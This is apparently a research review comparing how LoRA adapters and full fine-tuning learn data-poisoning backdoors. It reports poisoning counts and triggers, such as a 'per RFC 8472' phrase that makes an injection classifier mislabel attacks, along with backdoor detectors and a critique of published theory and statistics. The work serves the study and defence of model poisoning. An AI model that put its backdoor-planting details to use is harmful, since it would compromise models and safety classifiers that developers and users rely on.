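How much an adapter can store depends on its placement as well as its size. The feed-forward adapter stored 1.5 times as much as an attention adapter with about the same number of weights. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, it stored more than four times as much, although the attention adapters there were sensitive to the learning rate. An attack that fails through an attention-only adapter might therefore succeed through a feed-forward adapter of equal size.

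At 2 bits per weight, the earlier rank-8 adapter for Llama 2 7B, which has 20 million weights, could hold about 40 million bits. The 0.5% poisoning rate used earlier gives 212 poisoned records. If the attacker's preferred response in each record is 100 tokens long and each token carries at most 15 bits, memorising all the responses word for word would take at most 318,000 bits, or 0.8% of the adapter's capacity. A general rule such as "comply when the trigger is present" should need far less. The largest model that Tan and colleagues tested has 1.5 billion weights, so the 40 million figure is an extrapolation, but it would have to be more than 100 times too high for the poison not to fit.

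An adapter with enough capacity for a backdoor may still not learn it in training. Tan and colleagues also planted secret codes in the training data of a rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B. With supervised fine-tuning, the adapter stored 18.9 of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit code that appeared four times in the data, and 4.5 bits of one that appeared once. They then trained the same kind of adapter with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards the model's own sampled answers. This adapter stored none of the codes, because the model almost never guessed one and so was almost never rewarded for it.

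Rank does become a limit when an adapter has to store many facts. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 on invented phone books and on false statements such as "Paris is in Italy". Accuracy fell as they added entries, and it fell earlier at low ranks. Their low-rank adapters stored the most knowledge per trainable weight, whereas Tan and colleagues found that bits per weight rise with rank. The two groups measured different things. Back and colleagues counted how much text an adapter could hold before its accuracy dropped below a threshold, while Tan and colleagues added up partly memorised sequences after much longer training.

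### Lelle's poisoned classifier

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) studied in detail how a backdoor forms in an adapter. The adapters turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a classifier that labels prompts as benign or as prompt injections (text that tries to hijack a model's instructions). Each poisoned example was an injection labeled "benign" that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standards document. The study used supervised training on labels, not preference training, and its dataset had only 546 clean examples.

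The adapters had rank 16 and covered all the attention and feed-forward matrices. Attack success is the share of the 60 injections in the test set that the adapter failed to flag when the trigger was present:

| Poisoned examples | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2% |
| 15 | 31% |
| 17 | 39% |
| 19 | 56% |
| 21 | 79% |
| 22 | 69% |
| 23 | 92% |
| 24 | 94% |
| 25 | 100% |

The figures for 15 to 24 examples are averages over three runs. Success varied widely between runs in the middle of this range, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points at 22 examples, so a single run there is unreliable. Accuracy without the trigger stayed near 95%. Qwen 2.5 7B needed less poison, reaching 96% success with 15 examples.

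The backdoor also fired on phrases that were not in the adapter's training data. With 50 poisoned examples, other RFC citations triggered it 96% of the time if they included a section number and 90% if they did not. Citations of other standards in the same format, such as "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1", triggered it only 17% of the time. In terms of the linear example, the trigger direction $t$ appears to represent the token "RFC" rather than technical citations in general.

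Different inputs set off the backdoor in other set-ups. Llama 3.2 1B, trained on the same data, responded to the word "per" at the start of the prompt. In the two runs where the attack worked well, even a nonsense phrase beginning with "perfunctory" succeeded at least 85% of the time. With a longer trigger made of common words, the attack succeeded 79% of the time on Qwen 1.5B, and unrelated phrases had almost no effect. An attacker who chooses the trigger therefore doesn't fully control what sets off the backdoor.

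Lelle used this spillover to build a detector. It puts each of 21 phrases in front of known injections and records how often the adapter labels the injections benign. An adapter is suspicious if the average rate is high, or if one phrase's rate is much higher than the average. The test set had 30 poisoned adapters and 4 clean ones. Both measures had an AUC of 1.000, where AUC is the chance that a random poisoned adapter scores higher than a random clean one. The AUC was the same without the exact trigger in the list, as long as the list included other RFC citations. With no RFC citations, the AUC fell to about 0.92, and the detector missed four or five adapters, depending on the measure.

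The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because four clean adapters are too few to estimate a false alarm rate and Lelle set the alarm threshold using the same four. The threshold also worked on small sets of Qwen 7B and Llama 1B adapters, though each set had only one clean adapter. But for the longer trigger, the gap measure was useless when the list had no related phrases, because the clean adapter scored about as high as the poisoned ones.

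A second detector used only the weights. For each of the 196 adapted matrices, Lelle computed the Frobenius norm of the update, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and adjusted it for the matrix's size. The spread of these norms across matrices separated the same 34 adapters perfectly. Its AUC was only 0.645 on Qwen 7B, because the random seed affected the norms more than the poison did. The spread also failed on Llama 1B, although the average norm separated three poisoned adapters from three clean ones.

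In the 1.5B model, the backdoor depended mainly on the feed-forward matrices. Lelle ran a poisoned adapter and replaced some of its internal outputs with those of a clean adapter. Doing this for one type of feed-forward matrix in four of the later layers cut attack success from 73% to 3%. The same swap for the attention value matrices never brought the success rate below 47%.

An earlier study, *LoRA-as-an-Attack!* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), found a similar but less clear pattern by deleting parts of poisoned adapters on Llama 2 7B. Deleting the feed-forward part reduced the success rate of a backdoor that inserted the word "Amazon" from 92.5% to 35%, while deleting any one type of attention matrix left it at 75% or higher. For a second backdoor, which made the model negative about a politician, deleting the value matrices reduced the success rate almost as much as deleting the feed-forward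 part.

### Two meanings of "concentrate"

The claim that an adapter "concentrates" a backdoor can mean either that the update occupies few directions or that the same poisoned data have a stronger effect. Low rank guarantees only the first, whether the training data are clean or poisoned.

The rank of an update does not determine how strong the backdoor is. Shrinking $u$ in the linear example to a tenth of its size leaves the update at rank 1, but the triggered scores become $(2.6, 0.4)$ and the model refuses. Full-parameter training could learn the original $ut^\top$ alongside thousands of unrelated changes and still produce a full-strength backdoor. It can also represent every update that an adapter can, so low rank cannot raise the maximum strength of a backdoor. An adapter could be easier to poison only if adapter training found the backdoor more readily than full-parameter training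 did.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* that a backdoor is concentrated in a few of the directions available to an adapter. They trained rank-16 adapters on the attention matrices of one layer, and the poisoned ones had more of their update in its main direction, as measured by the largest singular value. In Llama 3.2 3B, that direction also pointed more clearly towards the attacker's word, "HACKED", as the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 5%. A classifier that combined the singular-value measure with four others identified all 100 test adapters correctly in each of three model families.

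Lelle reports the opposite and rejects the idea that a backdoor shows up as a dominant direction. Most measures of concentration performed close to chance. One exception was that the singular values of the feed-forward updates were less evenly spread in poisoned adapters, with an AUC of 0.917. The type of backdoor may explain some of the disagreement, since producing one fixed word is closer to the rank-one example than changing a classifier's decision. Both studies examined only adapters, so neither shows what a backdoor looks like in fully trained weights.

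In Lelle's test with 25 poisoned examples, the backdoor was weaker at rank 8, where attack success averaged 53%, than at ranks 16 and 32, where it averaged 100%. The test doesn't isolate the effect of rank, because alpha stayed at 16 and the scaling factor $\alpha/r$ therefore fell from 2 at rank 8 to 0.5 at rank 32. Tan and colleagues stored about 2.3 million bits in a rank-1 adapter on a Qwen model of the same size, so it is more likely that the rank-8 adapters had room for the backdoor but had not fully learned it in their 200 training steps.

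## How do rank and learning rate change what an adapter learns?

An adapter with enough capacity to learn a backdoor can still fail to learn it if training changes its weights too little. How much they change depends mainly on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The same learning rate produces a much smaller change through an adapter than through full-parameter training, so a study that uses one rate for both methods undertrains the adapter. Thinking Machines' *lora primer* warns that people often make this mistake when they adapt full-parameter code to LoRA.

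### How far the first step moves each weight

This example uses a square layer 4,096 wide, an adapter with Pathmanathan and colleagues' settings (rank 8 and alpha 16), and the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. On the first step, that estimate equals the gradient's own size, so Adam moves every weight by about the learning rate $\eta$, however large or small the gradient is. Full-parameter training therefore changes each entry of the layer's weight matrix $W$ by about $\eta$.

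In the adapter, $B$ starts at zero. The standard initialisation, which Thinking Machines also used, draws the entries of $A$ uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{d}$ and $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For this layer the limits are ±1/64, and the typical (root-mean-square) size of an entry is $1/\sqrt{3\times 4096}$, or 0.0090. Only $B$ moves on the first step, and each of its entries goes up or down by $\eta$. The weight in row $k$ and column $j$ then changes by

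$$\Delta W_{kj} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} (\pm\eta)\,A_{ij}$$

The eight terms have mixed signs and partly cancel, so their sum is typically $\sqrt{8}\times 0.0090\,\eta$, or $0.0255\,\eta$. Multiplying by $\alpha/r = 2$ gives $0.051\,\eta$, so at the same learning rate, the adapter changes each weight about one twentieth as much as full-parameter training does. For other settings, the fraction is $\alpha/\sqrt{3rd}$.

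This estimate assumes Adam, the standard initialisation, one learning rate for both $A$ and $B$, and no dropout. It measures only the size of the change. Full-parameter training moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, but the adapter's first change is largely random because $A$ is random. If the gradient's entries are normally distributed, the adapter's first step lowers the loss $\alpha/(\sqrt{3}\,d)$ times as much as the first full-parameter step, or about 1/440 as much.

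### What changes once A moves

From the second step on, $A$ also changes, with each entry moving by up to $\eta$ per step. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the entries take about 90 steps to move as far as their typical starting size. At the rate Pathmanathan and colleagues used, 0.0000141, this takes about 640 steps.

The change in $A$ affects the loss well before that, because it has a consistent direction. Goel (2025), in *LoRA Training Dynamics*, worked this out for a rank-1 adapter under plain gradient descent. $B$ first moves along $-GA^\top$, where $G$ is again the gradient for the full matrix. Writing $a$ for the single row of $A$ as a column vector, the next update to $A$ has the form

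$$a \leftarrow (I + c\,G^\top G)\,a$$

with $c$ a small positive number. Repeating this step turns $a$ towards the input direction to which the gradient responds most strongly, its top right singular vector. Goel trained Llama 3.2 1B on Tulu 3, a set of instructions and answers, and saw the two line up within a few steps.

In an idealised case, the gradient is the same rank-one matrix at every step. After $t$ steps of Adam, full-parameter training has changed each weight by $\eta t$. In the adapter, each entry of $A$ and $B$ has changed by $\eta t$, so their scaled product has changed each weight by roughly $\alpha\eta^2t^2$. The adapter's change matches that of full-parameter training after $1/(\alpha\eta)$ steps, which is 625 steps for an alpha of 16 and a learning rate of 0.0001.

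With Pathmanathan and colleagues' learning rate, catching up takes about 4,400 steps, or 1.7 epochs at their batch size. Real gradients change from batch to batch, so this isn't a prediction for their runs, but it suggests one reason their attack was still weak after two epochs and much stronger after five. The model also saw the poisoned records more times over five epochs, which would also have strengthened the attack.

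### The measured learning-rate ratio

Thinking Machines trained 14 Llama and Qwen models on Tulu 3, with and without LoRA, at a range of learning rates to find the best one for each method. The best rate for LoRA was 9.8 times the best rate for full-parameter training, and this ratio did not depend on the model's width and also held in reinforcement learning. For runs under about 100 steps, they suggest a ratio of 15, because $B$ is still small then and the adapter learns slowly. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) says that LoRA typically uses rates 10 to 100 times higher than full-parameter training.

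Nobody has fully explained the factor of ten. Thinking Machines tried to derive it by treating a full-rank adapter as equivalent to full-parameter training, and got the model's width divided by $2\alpha$, which would be 128 for the 4,096-wide layer above. Goel argues that such derivations fail because they treat $A$ as random throughout. To check this, Goel started $A$ in the top direction of the first gradient instead of at random. A rank-1 adapter had the same best learning rate as full-parameter training in 100-step runs on Llama 3.2 3B with this change.

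*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) analyzes LoRA training with a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. It splits the change in a layer's output into the parts due to the change in $B$, the change in $A$, and the two combined. With the usual initialization and a multiplier of $1/r$, the theory predicts that the best learning rate doesn't depend on rank. If the multiplier is constant instead, the best rate halves each time the rank quadruples. Experiments on language and vision models broadly confirmed both patterns.

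Their theory implies that the ratio between the two methods' best learning rates grows with the square root of the model's width, so a model four times as wide would need twice the ratio. Their experiments do not test this directly, and there was no such trend in Thinking Machines' 14-model sweep. For a poisoning study, it is safer to start from a ratio of ten and search around it.

Chen and colleagues also found that if $B$ starts with random values, $A$ starts at zero and the multiplier is 1, the best learning rate for the adapter is close to the best one for full-parameter training in most of their models. A researcher could find the rate with adapter runs, which take less compute, and then use it for full-parameter training.

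### What comparisons on clean data found

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared the two methods on Llama 2 7B. They trained on code and mathematics, either with about 100 million tokens of questions and answers or with up to 20 billion tokens of general text from the field. The adapters covered all attention and feed-forward matrices. The scores are the percentage of test problems solved:

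| Trained weights | Code questions, 4 epochs | Maths questions, 4 epochs | Code text, 20 billion tokens | Maths text, 20 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 16 | 35.8 | 58.0 | 16.2 | 15.8 |
| Rank 64 | 41.7 | 62.4 | 19.6 | 16.3 |
| Rank 256 | 49.8 | 62.5 | 22.4 | 20.2 |
| Every weight | 47.0 | 64.2 | 26.3 | 29.3 |

When Biderman and colleagues trained on questions and answers, the rank-256 adapter roughly matched full-parameter training, while rank 16 was clearly worse. On the much larger text datasets, every adapter fell behind full-parameter training. The rank-256 adapter's 2.8-point lead on the code test is weak evidence of a real difference, because the test has only 164 problems and they trained one model per setting. The gap on code text is also less certain. They report searching for the best learning rate for each method, but both ended up with 0.00001, which would be low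 for an adapter by the ten-to-one rule.

When trained on Tülu-v2-mix, a general chat dataset, even the rank-16 adapter scored within one standard error of full-parameter training on conversation quality. Preference datasets, such as the 42,500 comparisons used in several poisoning studies, are closer in size to the question sets than to the 20-billion-token datasets. This evidence makes it unlikely that a well-tuned adapter would do much worse overall than full-parameter training.

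Thinking Machines later compared adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full-parameter training on Tulu 3 and on OpenThoughts3, a set of reasoning examples. They searched over learning rates for every setting and measured average loss instead of problems solved. High-rank adapters followed nearly the same learning curve as full-parameter training. Lower-rank adapters followed it at first but then fell behind, and those with the lowest ranks fell behind soonest. Thinking Machines attributes this to the adapters running out of capacity.

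"LoRA Without Regret" reports that, on 10,000 OpenThoughts3 examples, large batches worsened LoRA's loss more than that of full-parameter training, and the gap was the same at every rank. The paper suggests that this may be because the product $BA$ is harder to optimise than a full matrix. Researchers who use large batches in a poisoning study could therefore find weaker backdoors in adapters and wrongly attribute the weakness to low rank.

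LoRA and full-parameter training can produce different models even when their test scores are equal. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to equal accuracy with both methods on six classification tasks. They then compared the main directions of each weight matrix before and after training. LoRA often added strong directions unlike any in the original matrix, which they call "intruder dimensions". These almost never appeared after full-parameter training.

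The adapters also lost less of RoBERTa's original language ability, which agrees with Biderman and colleagues' results on Llama. But when Shuttleworth and colleagues used other values of alpha and learning rate, their adapters forgot more than full-parameter training did, with almost the same task accuracy. Changing these two settings might also reverse the result for backdoors.

Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, show how easily one learning rate can produce a false winner. They reviewed 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 reported results at a single fixed learning rate. They then tested nine variants against ordinary LoRA over wide ranges of learning rates. One of these is PiSSA, which starts the adapter from the strongest directions of the original weights. The table gives accuracy on maths problems for Gemma 3 1B, with rank 128 and a batch size of 64:

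| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5 | 20.7 |
| 0.00063 | 20.5 | 19.1 |
| 0.002 | 13.3 | 9.6 |

At the lowest of these learning rates, PiSSA solves 50% more problems than LoRA, but at each method's best rate they are almost equal. Lee and colleagues found that the best results of the different methods were within about 2 percentage points of each other across their experiments. They link the differences in best learning rate to the curvature of the loss at the start of training. On Qwen3 0.6B, the curvature for PiSSA was about ten times as high as for LoRA, and PiSSA's best learning rate was ten times lower.

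The same mistake could easily affect a backdoor comparison. If both methods use a learning rate of 0.00002, the full-parameter model might learn a backdoor that the adapter misses. At 0.0002, the adapter might look better because full-parameter training has become unstable.

### Settings that can look like an effect of rank

Published backdoor studies use very different settings even when all of them train adapters. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) uses rank 8 and a learning rate of 0.0002 for one epoch. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) uses rank 32 and 0.00005 for three. The last column below applies the formula $\alpha/\sqrt{3rd}$ to a 4,096-wide layer. It gives the learning rate at which full-parameter training would make a first change of the same size:

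| Study | Rank | Alpha | Learning rate | Full-parameter rate with the same first change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | 8 | 16 | 0.0000141 | 0.0000007 |
| Fu and colleagues | 16 | 16 | 0.0003 | 0.0000108 |
| *Shared Latent Structures* | 8 | 16 | 0.0002 | 0.0000102 |
| *LoRA-Patch* | 32 | 64 | 0.00005 | 0.0000051 |

Fu et al. and Pathmanathan et al. both used DPO, but the first change is 15 times larger with Fu et al.'s settings. Readers can tell very little from the rank alone about how strongly an adapter was trained.

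Raising the rank with alpha fixed lowers the factor $\alpha/r$, but Thinking Machines explain why this doesn't weaken higher-rank adapters at the start of training. The product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ parts, each with the same expected first update. Dividing by $r$ averages these parts, so the expected update is the same at any rank, and a higher rank only reduces the random variation around it.

Lelle's rank test is therefore fairer than the falling $\alpha/r$ suggests. The backdoor was weaker at rank 8 than at ranks 16 and 32, which could be because rank affects how fast an adapter learns a backdoor. But Lelle used a learning rate of 0.0002 at every rank and did not try other rates or longer training at rank 8, either of which might close the gap.

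Researchers still disagree about the best alpha. Biderman and colleagues found that a rank-256 adapter did much better with an alpha of 512 than with 32 or 256, at every learning rate they tried. Thinking Machines kept alpha at 32 for all ranks and could not improve on it. Alpha and the learning rate are not interchangeable, because raising alpha and lowering the learning rate to compensate leaves the first update the same size but makes $A$ change direction more slowly.

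Adapters on the attention matrices alone learn less than adapters on the feed-forward matrices. In Thinking Machines' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, an attention-only adapter of rank 256 did worse than a feed-forward adapter of rank 128, although both had about 250 million trainable weights. Adding attention adapters to the feed-forward ones didn't improve results further. Biderman and colleagues also found that most of the benefit came from adapting the feed-forward matrices, and Lelle's backdoor depended mainly on those matrices too.

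Many LoRA recipes use dropout, which randomly switches off some of the adapter's inputs during training. *LoRA-Patch* drops 5% of them, and Lelle drops none. Full-parameter training usually has no equivalent, so a comparison should set dropout to zero or test its effect separately.

To save more memory, some researchers quantise the frozen base weights, storing them at lower precision. Combined with adapters, this is called QLoRA. Quantising changes the starting model, so the adapter and full-parameter runs no longer begin from the same weights. Biderman and colleagues cite conflicting results on clean data, with one group finding that QLoRA matched full-parameter training on Llama 1 models and another finding that it fell short on Llama 2. Lelle also used a quantised base model.

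Adapters often need more passes over the data than full-parameter training. On Biderman and colleagues' maths questions, full-parameter training reached 64.1% after two epochs, while the rank-256 adapter needed eight to reach its best score of 63.4%. Comparing the two methods after one epoch therefore measures learning speed, and an adapter that hasn't learned a backdoor by then may learn it in four epochs.

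The one-twentieth estimate relies on Adam's updates not scaling with the gradient's size, so plain gradient descent gives a different ratio. Biderman and colleagues got better code scores with the LionW optimiser for both LoRA and full-parameter training. The best learning rate also depends on batch size. In Lee and colleagues' tests on Gemma 3 1B, LoRA's best rate rose from 0.0002 to 0.0011 as the batch size grew from 16 to 128.

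### A matched comparison

A fair test of whether LoRA changes backdoor learning needs the same starting model, data, optimiser, batch size and numerical precision for LoRA and full-parameter training. It should include several ranks, for example 8, 64 and 256, with adapters on all attention and feed-forward matrices. A further run that trains only those same matrices at full rank would separate the effect of rank from the effect of training extra parts of the model, such as the trigger's word embeddings.

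The experiment then has three stages:

1. **Tune on clean data.** Each method gets its own search over learning rates, wide enough that results get worse on both sides of the best value. The researcher picks the rate by performance on held-out clean preferences and fixes it before looking at any attack result. Choosing the rate that gives the strongest attack would answer a different question, about the worst case.

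2. **Match the clean models.** The researcher saves each run at several points and pairs up checkpoints that perform equally well on clean preferences and have moved equally far from the reference model. The KL divergence on prompts without the trigger can measure that distance. Prompts with the trigger have to stay out of this measurement, because a working backdoor increases the distance on them and matching would remove part of the effect under study.

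3. **Vary the poison.** Every method trains on the same poisoned records, at several poisoning rates and with several random seeds. The result is a curve of attack success against poisoning rate for each method.

Similar clean performance is weak evidence that two models are comparable. Lelle's adapters had clean accuracies of 96.3%, 95.7% and 95.4% at ranks 8, 16 and 32, yet the rank-8 backdoor worked only about half as often. Also matching how far the models have moved from their starting point controls for the overall amount of change. The researcher should report the tuned models before this matching too, because a developer would normally use those. If a difference between the tuned models disappears after matching, it probably comes from how far each method moves the model.

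Comparing two methods at a single poisoning rate can give almost any result, depending on the rate chosen, because the methods can easily tie at a rate where the attack always fails or always works. Rank 8 reached 53% success with 25 poisoned examples, a level that Lelle's curve for rank 16 reaches at about 19. Reporting the poisoning rate at which each method reaches 50% success would show such differences.

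Random variation between runs is largest on the steep part of the curve, where Lelle recorded a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. With that much variation, a study needs about 20 runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points at one poisoning rate, or about six runs per method for a difference of 40 points. Using the same seeds and records for each method may reduce these numbers, and fitting one curve to all poisoning rates makes better use of the runs.

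Even a modest version of this experiment would require 120 training runs after tuning, with three adapter ranks and full-parameter training each run at six poisoning rates with five seeds. Smaller models would make this practical, but Lelle's 7B model needed fewer poisoned examples than the 1.5B one, so the position of the curve may not carry over to larger models.

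## Do adapters resist backdoors better than full training in supervised tests?

Results from supervised tests conflict. *Breaking PEFT Limitations* (Zhao, Gan and colleagues, 2024) found that backdoors were much harder to plant through adapters, and *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) mostly agrees. But *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) recorded an average success rate of 43.1% through adapters and 4.7% through full-parameter training.

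Liang and colleagues also offer a mathematical theory of why adapters should resist backdoors. It predicts that adapters are more vulnerable than full training to untargeted poisoning, in which an attacker flips labels at random to make the model less accurate.

### The neural tangent kernel

The theory uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much training on one example changes a model's output for another. Let $f(x)$ be one of the model's outputs for the input $x$, such as its score for "positive review". A small gradient step on a training example $x'$ changes that output by about

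$$\Delta f(x)\approx-\eta\,e(x')\,K(x,x'),\qquad K(x,x')=\sum_p\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_p}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $e(x')$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output on $x'$, and the sum runs over all trainable weights $\theta_p$. If $K(x,x')$ is zero, training on $x'$ does not change the output for $x$. A backdoor spreads from the poisoned examples to new prompts with the trigger when the kernel between them is large.

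The kernel normally changes as the weights change. In an infinitely wide network it stays at its starting value, so one can work out the whole course of training from the model's state before the first step. Liang and colleagues assume that fine-tuning behaves this way, and in their slides they cite earlier evidence that it does when the task is phrased as a text prompt.

### How an adapter changes the kernel

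Consider one layer that computes $y=Wx$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$ on the training example $x'$. A step of full-parameter training changes $W$ by $-\eta\,g\,x'^\top$, so the layer's output for another input $x$ changes by

$$-\eta\,g\,(x'^\top x)$$

Apart from a scaling factor, an adapter's first step changes $W$ by the same amount multiplied by $A^\top A$, as shown earlier, so the output for $x$ changes by

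$$-\eta\,g\,(x'^\top A^\top A\,x)$$

The only difference is that the adapter's kernel has $A^\top A$ between the two inputs, where the full-parameter kernel has the identity matrix $I$. The adapter's kernel therefore equals the full-parameter kernel plus a term containing $A^\top A-I$. If no eigenvalue of $A^\top A-I$ is positive, the adapter never responds more strongly to an example than full-parameter training does.

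BERT-large, an older language model, has layers that are $n=1{,}024$ wide. The usual initialisation gives the entries of $A$ a variance of $1/(3n)$, or 1/3,072. At rank 8, $A$ has eight rows of 1,024 entries, and each row has a squared length of about 1,024/3,072, or 1/3. Random rows this long are almost perpendicular to each other. $A^\top A$ therefore has eight eigenvalues near 1/3 (roughly 0.28 to 0.40, because the rows are not exactly perpendicular) and 1,016 eigenvalues of zero. Subtracting the identity lowers each eigenvalue by 1:

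| Matrix | 8 directions | Other 1,016 directions |
|---|---|---|
| $A^\top A$ | about 1/3 | 0 |
| $A^\top A-I$ | about −2/3 | −1 |

Liang and colleagues give different numbers in their theorem. They state that $A^\top A-I$ is negative semi-definite, meaning that it has no positive eigenvalues, but then list $r$ eigenvalues equal to $\sigma^2n$ and $n-r$ equal to zero, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance. For BERT-large, eight eigenvalues would then be +1/3, so the matrix could not be negative semi-definite. The listed values are those of $A^\top A$, as the proof confirms.

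Correcting the slip doesn't change the theorem's conclusion, but it makes the predicted effect much larger. According to the listed values, 1,016 directions would be the same under both methods, but the adapter's first step actually ignores those directions. Averaged over random choices of $A$, the adapter's kernel along any given input direction, such as the one that represents a trigger, is $r/(3n)$, or 1/384, of its full-parameter value.

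More seriously, the theory leaves out the scaling factor $\alpha/r$, which multiplies $A^\top A$ by $(\alpha/r)^2$. With the common choice $\alpha=2r$, the eight eigenvalues near 1/3 become 4/3, and subtracting the identity leaves +1/3. The adapter then learns faster than full-parameter training in eight directions and not at all in the rest. With the usual initialisation, the theorem fails whenever $\alpha/r$ is above about 1.73, and Pathmanathan and colleagues used 2. At that setting, the average over directions is still only 1/96 of the full-parameter value, so a slow first step remains likely for a typical trigger but is no longer guaranteed.

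### From a smaller kernel to two predictions

To turn the kernel into a statement about attacks, Liang and colleagues use the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how sensitive the model is to changes in its weights. They summarise its eigenvalues in two numbers:

- **Information bits** are half the logarithm of the product of the non-zero eigenvalues. Liang and colleagues interpret a low value as a small space in which to hide a backdoor.
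- **Rényi entropy** depends on the sum of the eigenvalues raised to a chosen power. They interpret a low value as less ability to fit clean and poisoned examples together.

They argue that both numbers are lower for LoRA. They therefore predict that an adapter resists backdoors better, because it has less room for them, but is harmed more by random label flips, because it has less capacity to learn the correct pattern despite the noise.

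The argument about information bits has a gap. A smaller kernel doesn't always mean fewer bits, because the product leaves out eigenvalues of zero. Suppose full-parameter training gives eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, whose product is 0.01. An adapter that shrinks them to 1/3 and 0 has a smaller kernel in every direction, but the product of its non-zero eigenvalues is 1/3, so it has more information bits. Neither number is an attack success rate, so both predictions depend on how the numbers are interpreted.

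The assumption of a fixed kernel is also doubtful for adapters. Once $B$ is no longer zero, $A$ starts to train as well, and the output for $x$ changes by a second amount:

$$-\eta\,BB^\top g\,(x'^\top x)$$

This term contains the plain product $x'^\top x$, as in full-parameter training, so the adapter can now respond to all 1,024 input directions. If $A$ did not respond to the trigger at the start, training can change $A$ so that it does from the second step on. The theory leaves out this process, though an adapter would be expected to learn most triggers this way. Real layers are also far from infinitely wide.

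A smaller kernel slows learning from clean examples as well as poisoned ones. The theory compares the two methods at the same learning rate and number of steps, but a developer would normally raise the rate or train for longer until the adapter performed well. The theory therefore predicts that an adapter learns more slowly at equal settings, but it doesn't show that a well-trained adapter resists backdoors.

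Liang and colleagues acknowledge part of this. Under the theory, the variance used to initialise $A$ should affect how well the model withstands untargeted poisoning. They found no clear relationship and concluded that real LoRA training does not strictly follow the fixed-kernel theory.

### Results on six classification tasks

Liang and colleagues tested the predictions on six tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests in which the model assigns a label to a sentence or a pair of sentences. They trained with five random seeds and learning rates of 0.00003 and 0.000003.

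As predicted, the adapters resisted backdoors better than full-parameter training but did worse under random label flipping, with gaps of up to 30 points. A higher rank made them more robust to random flips but easier to backdoor, and so more like fully trained models.

These figures from Liang and colleagues are accuracies on inputs that contained the trigger, not attack success rates, so a high score means that the backdoor failed. Even a perfect backdoor would leave accuracy at 50% if half the test inputs already had the label that the attacker wants. A model with 90% clean accuracy could then lose at most 40 points, so a 30-point gap would be most of the possible range.

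Undertrained adapters could produce the whole pattern. An adapter that has learned little by the end of training won't have picked up a rare trigger, so it looks robust to backdoors. It will also have learned less of the correct task from a mixture of right and wrong labels, which makes it look vulnerable to random label flips. Learning rates around 0.00003 are usual for training every weight of a model like BERT, and by the ten-to-one rule an adapter would need about 0.0003. If the multiplier on $BA$ stays fixed as rank rises, a higher-rank adapter also learns faster, which would account for the effects of rank.

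Repeating the tests at each method's best learning rate would help distinguish this explanation from the theory. Nobody seems to have published this test.

The lead author has since described the backdoor result in stronger terms, calling backdoors "inherently high-rank signals" that a low-rank adapter weakens (Liang, 2026, *LoRA Security*). This is hard to reconcile with the successful attacks through adapters of rank 8 and 16 described earlier, or with the fact that a rank-one update can store a simple backdoor exactly. Liang also writes that a higher rank helps robustness, which matches the earlier paper's results for random label flips but contradicts its results for backdoors.

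### A gap of six prompts

Liang and colleagues also ran a test on text generation, which is closer to how people use chat models. They poisoned 2% of the training data for Llama 3.2 3B and compared attack success in three settings. Every percentage they report is a whole number of successes out of 99, so the test set almost certainly had 99 prompts:

| Full-parameter training | LoRA | Difference in prompts |
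|---|---|---|
| 90.91% (90 of 99) | 84.85% (84 of 99) | 6 |
| 92.93% (92 of 99) | 88.89% (88 of 99) | 4 |
| 86.87% (86 of 99) | 84.85% (84 of 99) | 2 |

All three differences favour the theory, but they are small enough to be chance. For the largest one, the success rate over both models together is 174 of 198, or 0.8788. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives

$$z=\frac{0.9091-0.8485}{\sqrt{0.8788\times0.1212\times\left(\frac{1}{99}+\frac{1}{99}\right)}}\approx1.3$$

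The usual threshold for statistical significance is a $z$ of 1.96. If the two models had the same true success rate, a gap at least this large would appear about 19% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3 points against LoRA to 15 points in its favour. Pooling all three settings gives 268 successes against 256, each out of 297, and a $z$ of about 1.5, also below the threshold.

This calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent. If both models answered the same 99 prompts, a paired test would be more sensitive, but it needs the result for each prompt. In that test, the six-prompt gap would be significant at the 5% level only if the attack never succeeded with LoRA on a prompt where it failed with full-parameter training. One such prompt would raise the p-value from 0.03 to 0.07.

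Reliably detecting a true gap of six points at these success rates would take about 450 prompts per model. That estimate accounts for the choice of prompts but not for random variation between training runs. The attack also worked at least 84% of the time in every case, which leaves little room for the methods to differ, so a lower poisoning rate would have been a better test.

### Earlier evidence that adapters learn backdoors poorly

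Zhao and colleagues had found much larger gaps a year earlier. They trained OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, to classify film reviews (SST-2), customer reviews (CR) and news stories (AG's News). Attack success is the share of test inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. The four attacks use different kinds of trigger:

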